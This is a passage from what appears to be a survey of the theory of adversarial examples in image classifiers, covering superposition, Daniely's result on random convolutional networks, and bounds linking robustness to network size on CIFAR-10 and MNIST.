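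*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the previous one. It proposes that adversarial training discards fragile features, so the network has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. On an artificial dataset designed so that certain features were fragile, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those features. If this explanation is right, the fall in superposition after adversarial training may be a side effect of becoming robust, which makes it weaker evidence that superposition causes fragility.

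Superposition also relies on high-dimensional geometry, since only a high-dimensional space has room for many almost perpendicular directions. But that space is inside the network, so the argument doesn't depend on how photographs spread through pixel space. Superposition can't be the only cause of nearby errors, because the quadratic network on the spheres had 1,000 hidden units for 500 input dimensions and still made errors near typical points after training on a million points.

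### Network architecture

Some networks have adversarial examples even before training. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that for any fixed input, a convolutional network with random weights very probably gives the opposite answer on some nearby input. The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the random weights, so it needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

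The distances are modest only when each position in the input has many channels. For a fully connected first layer, which treats the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as one position, the theorem for networks with odd activation functions gives a 95% chance that some perturbation no longer than about 20% of the image's length changes the network's answer. For a convolutional layer over three colour channels, the same formula gives a distance greater than the image's length. Daniely's result also concerns untrained networks, and training could make them more or less robust.

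Network size may also matter. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved that a classifier that fits noisy training data must have a small average distance to its decision border unless its number of parameters is on the order of the number of training examples times the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, that is about 150 million parameters. If the relevant dimension is about 20, as for natural images of a single class, it is about one million. Common CIFAR-10 networks have roughly 10 to 40 million parameters, so whether they are too small depends on which dimension is relevant.

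The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, and the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 cast doubt on this for whole images in pixel space. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the assumption could hold instead on the data manifold, which has a smaller dimension. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks did have a larger average distance to the border.
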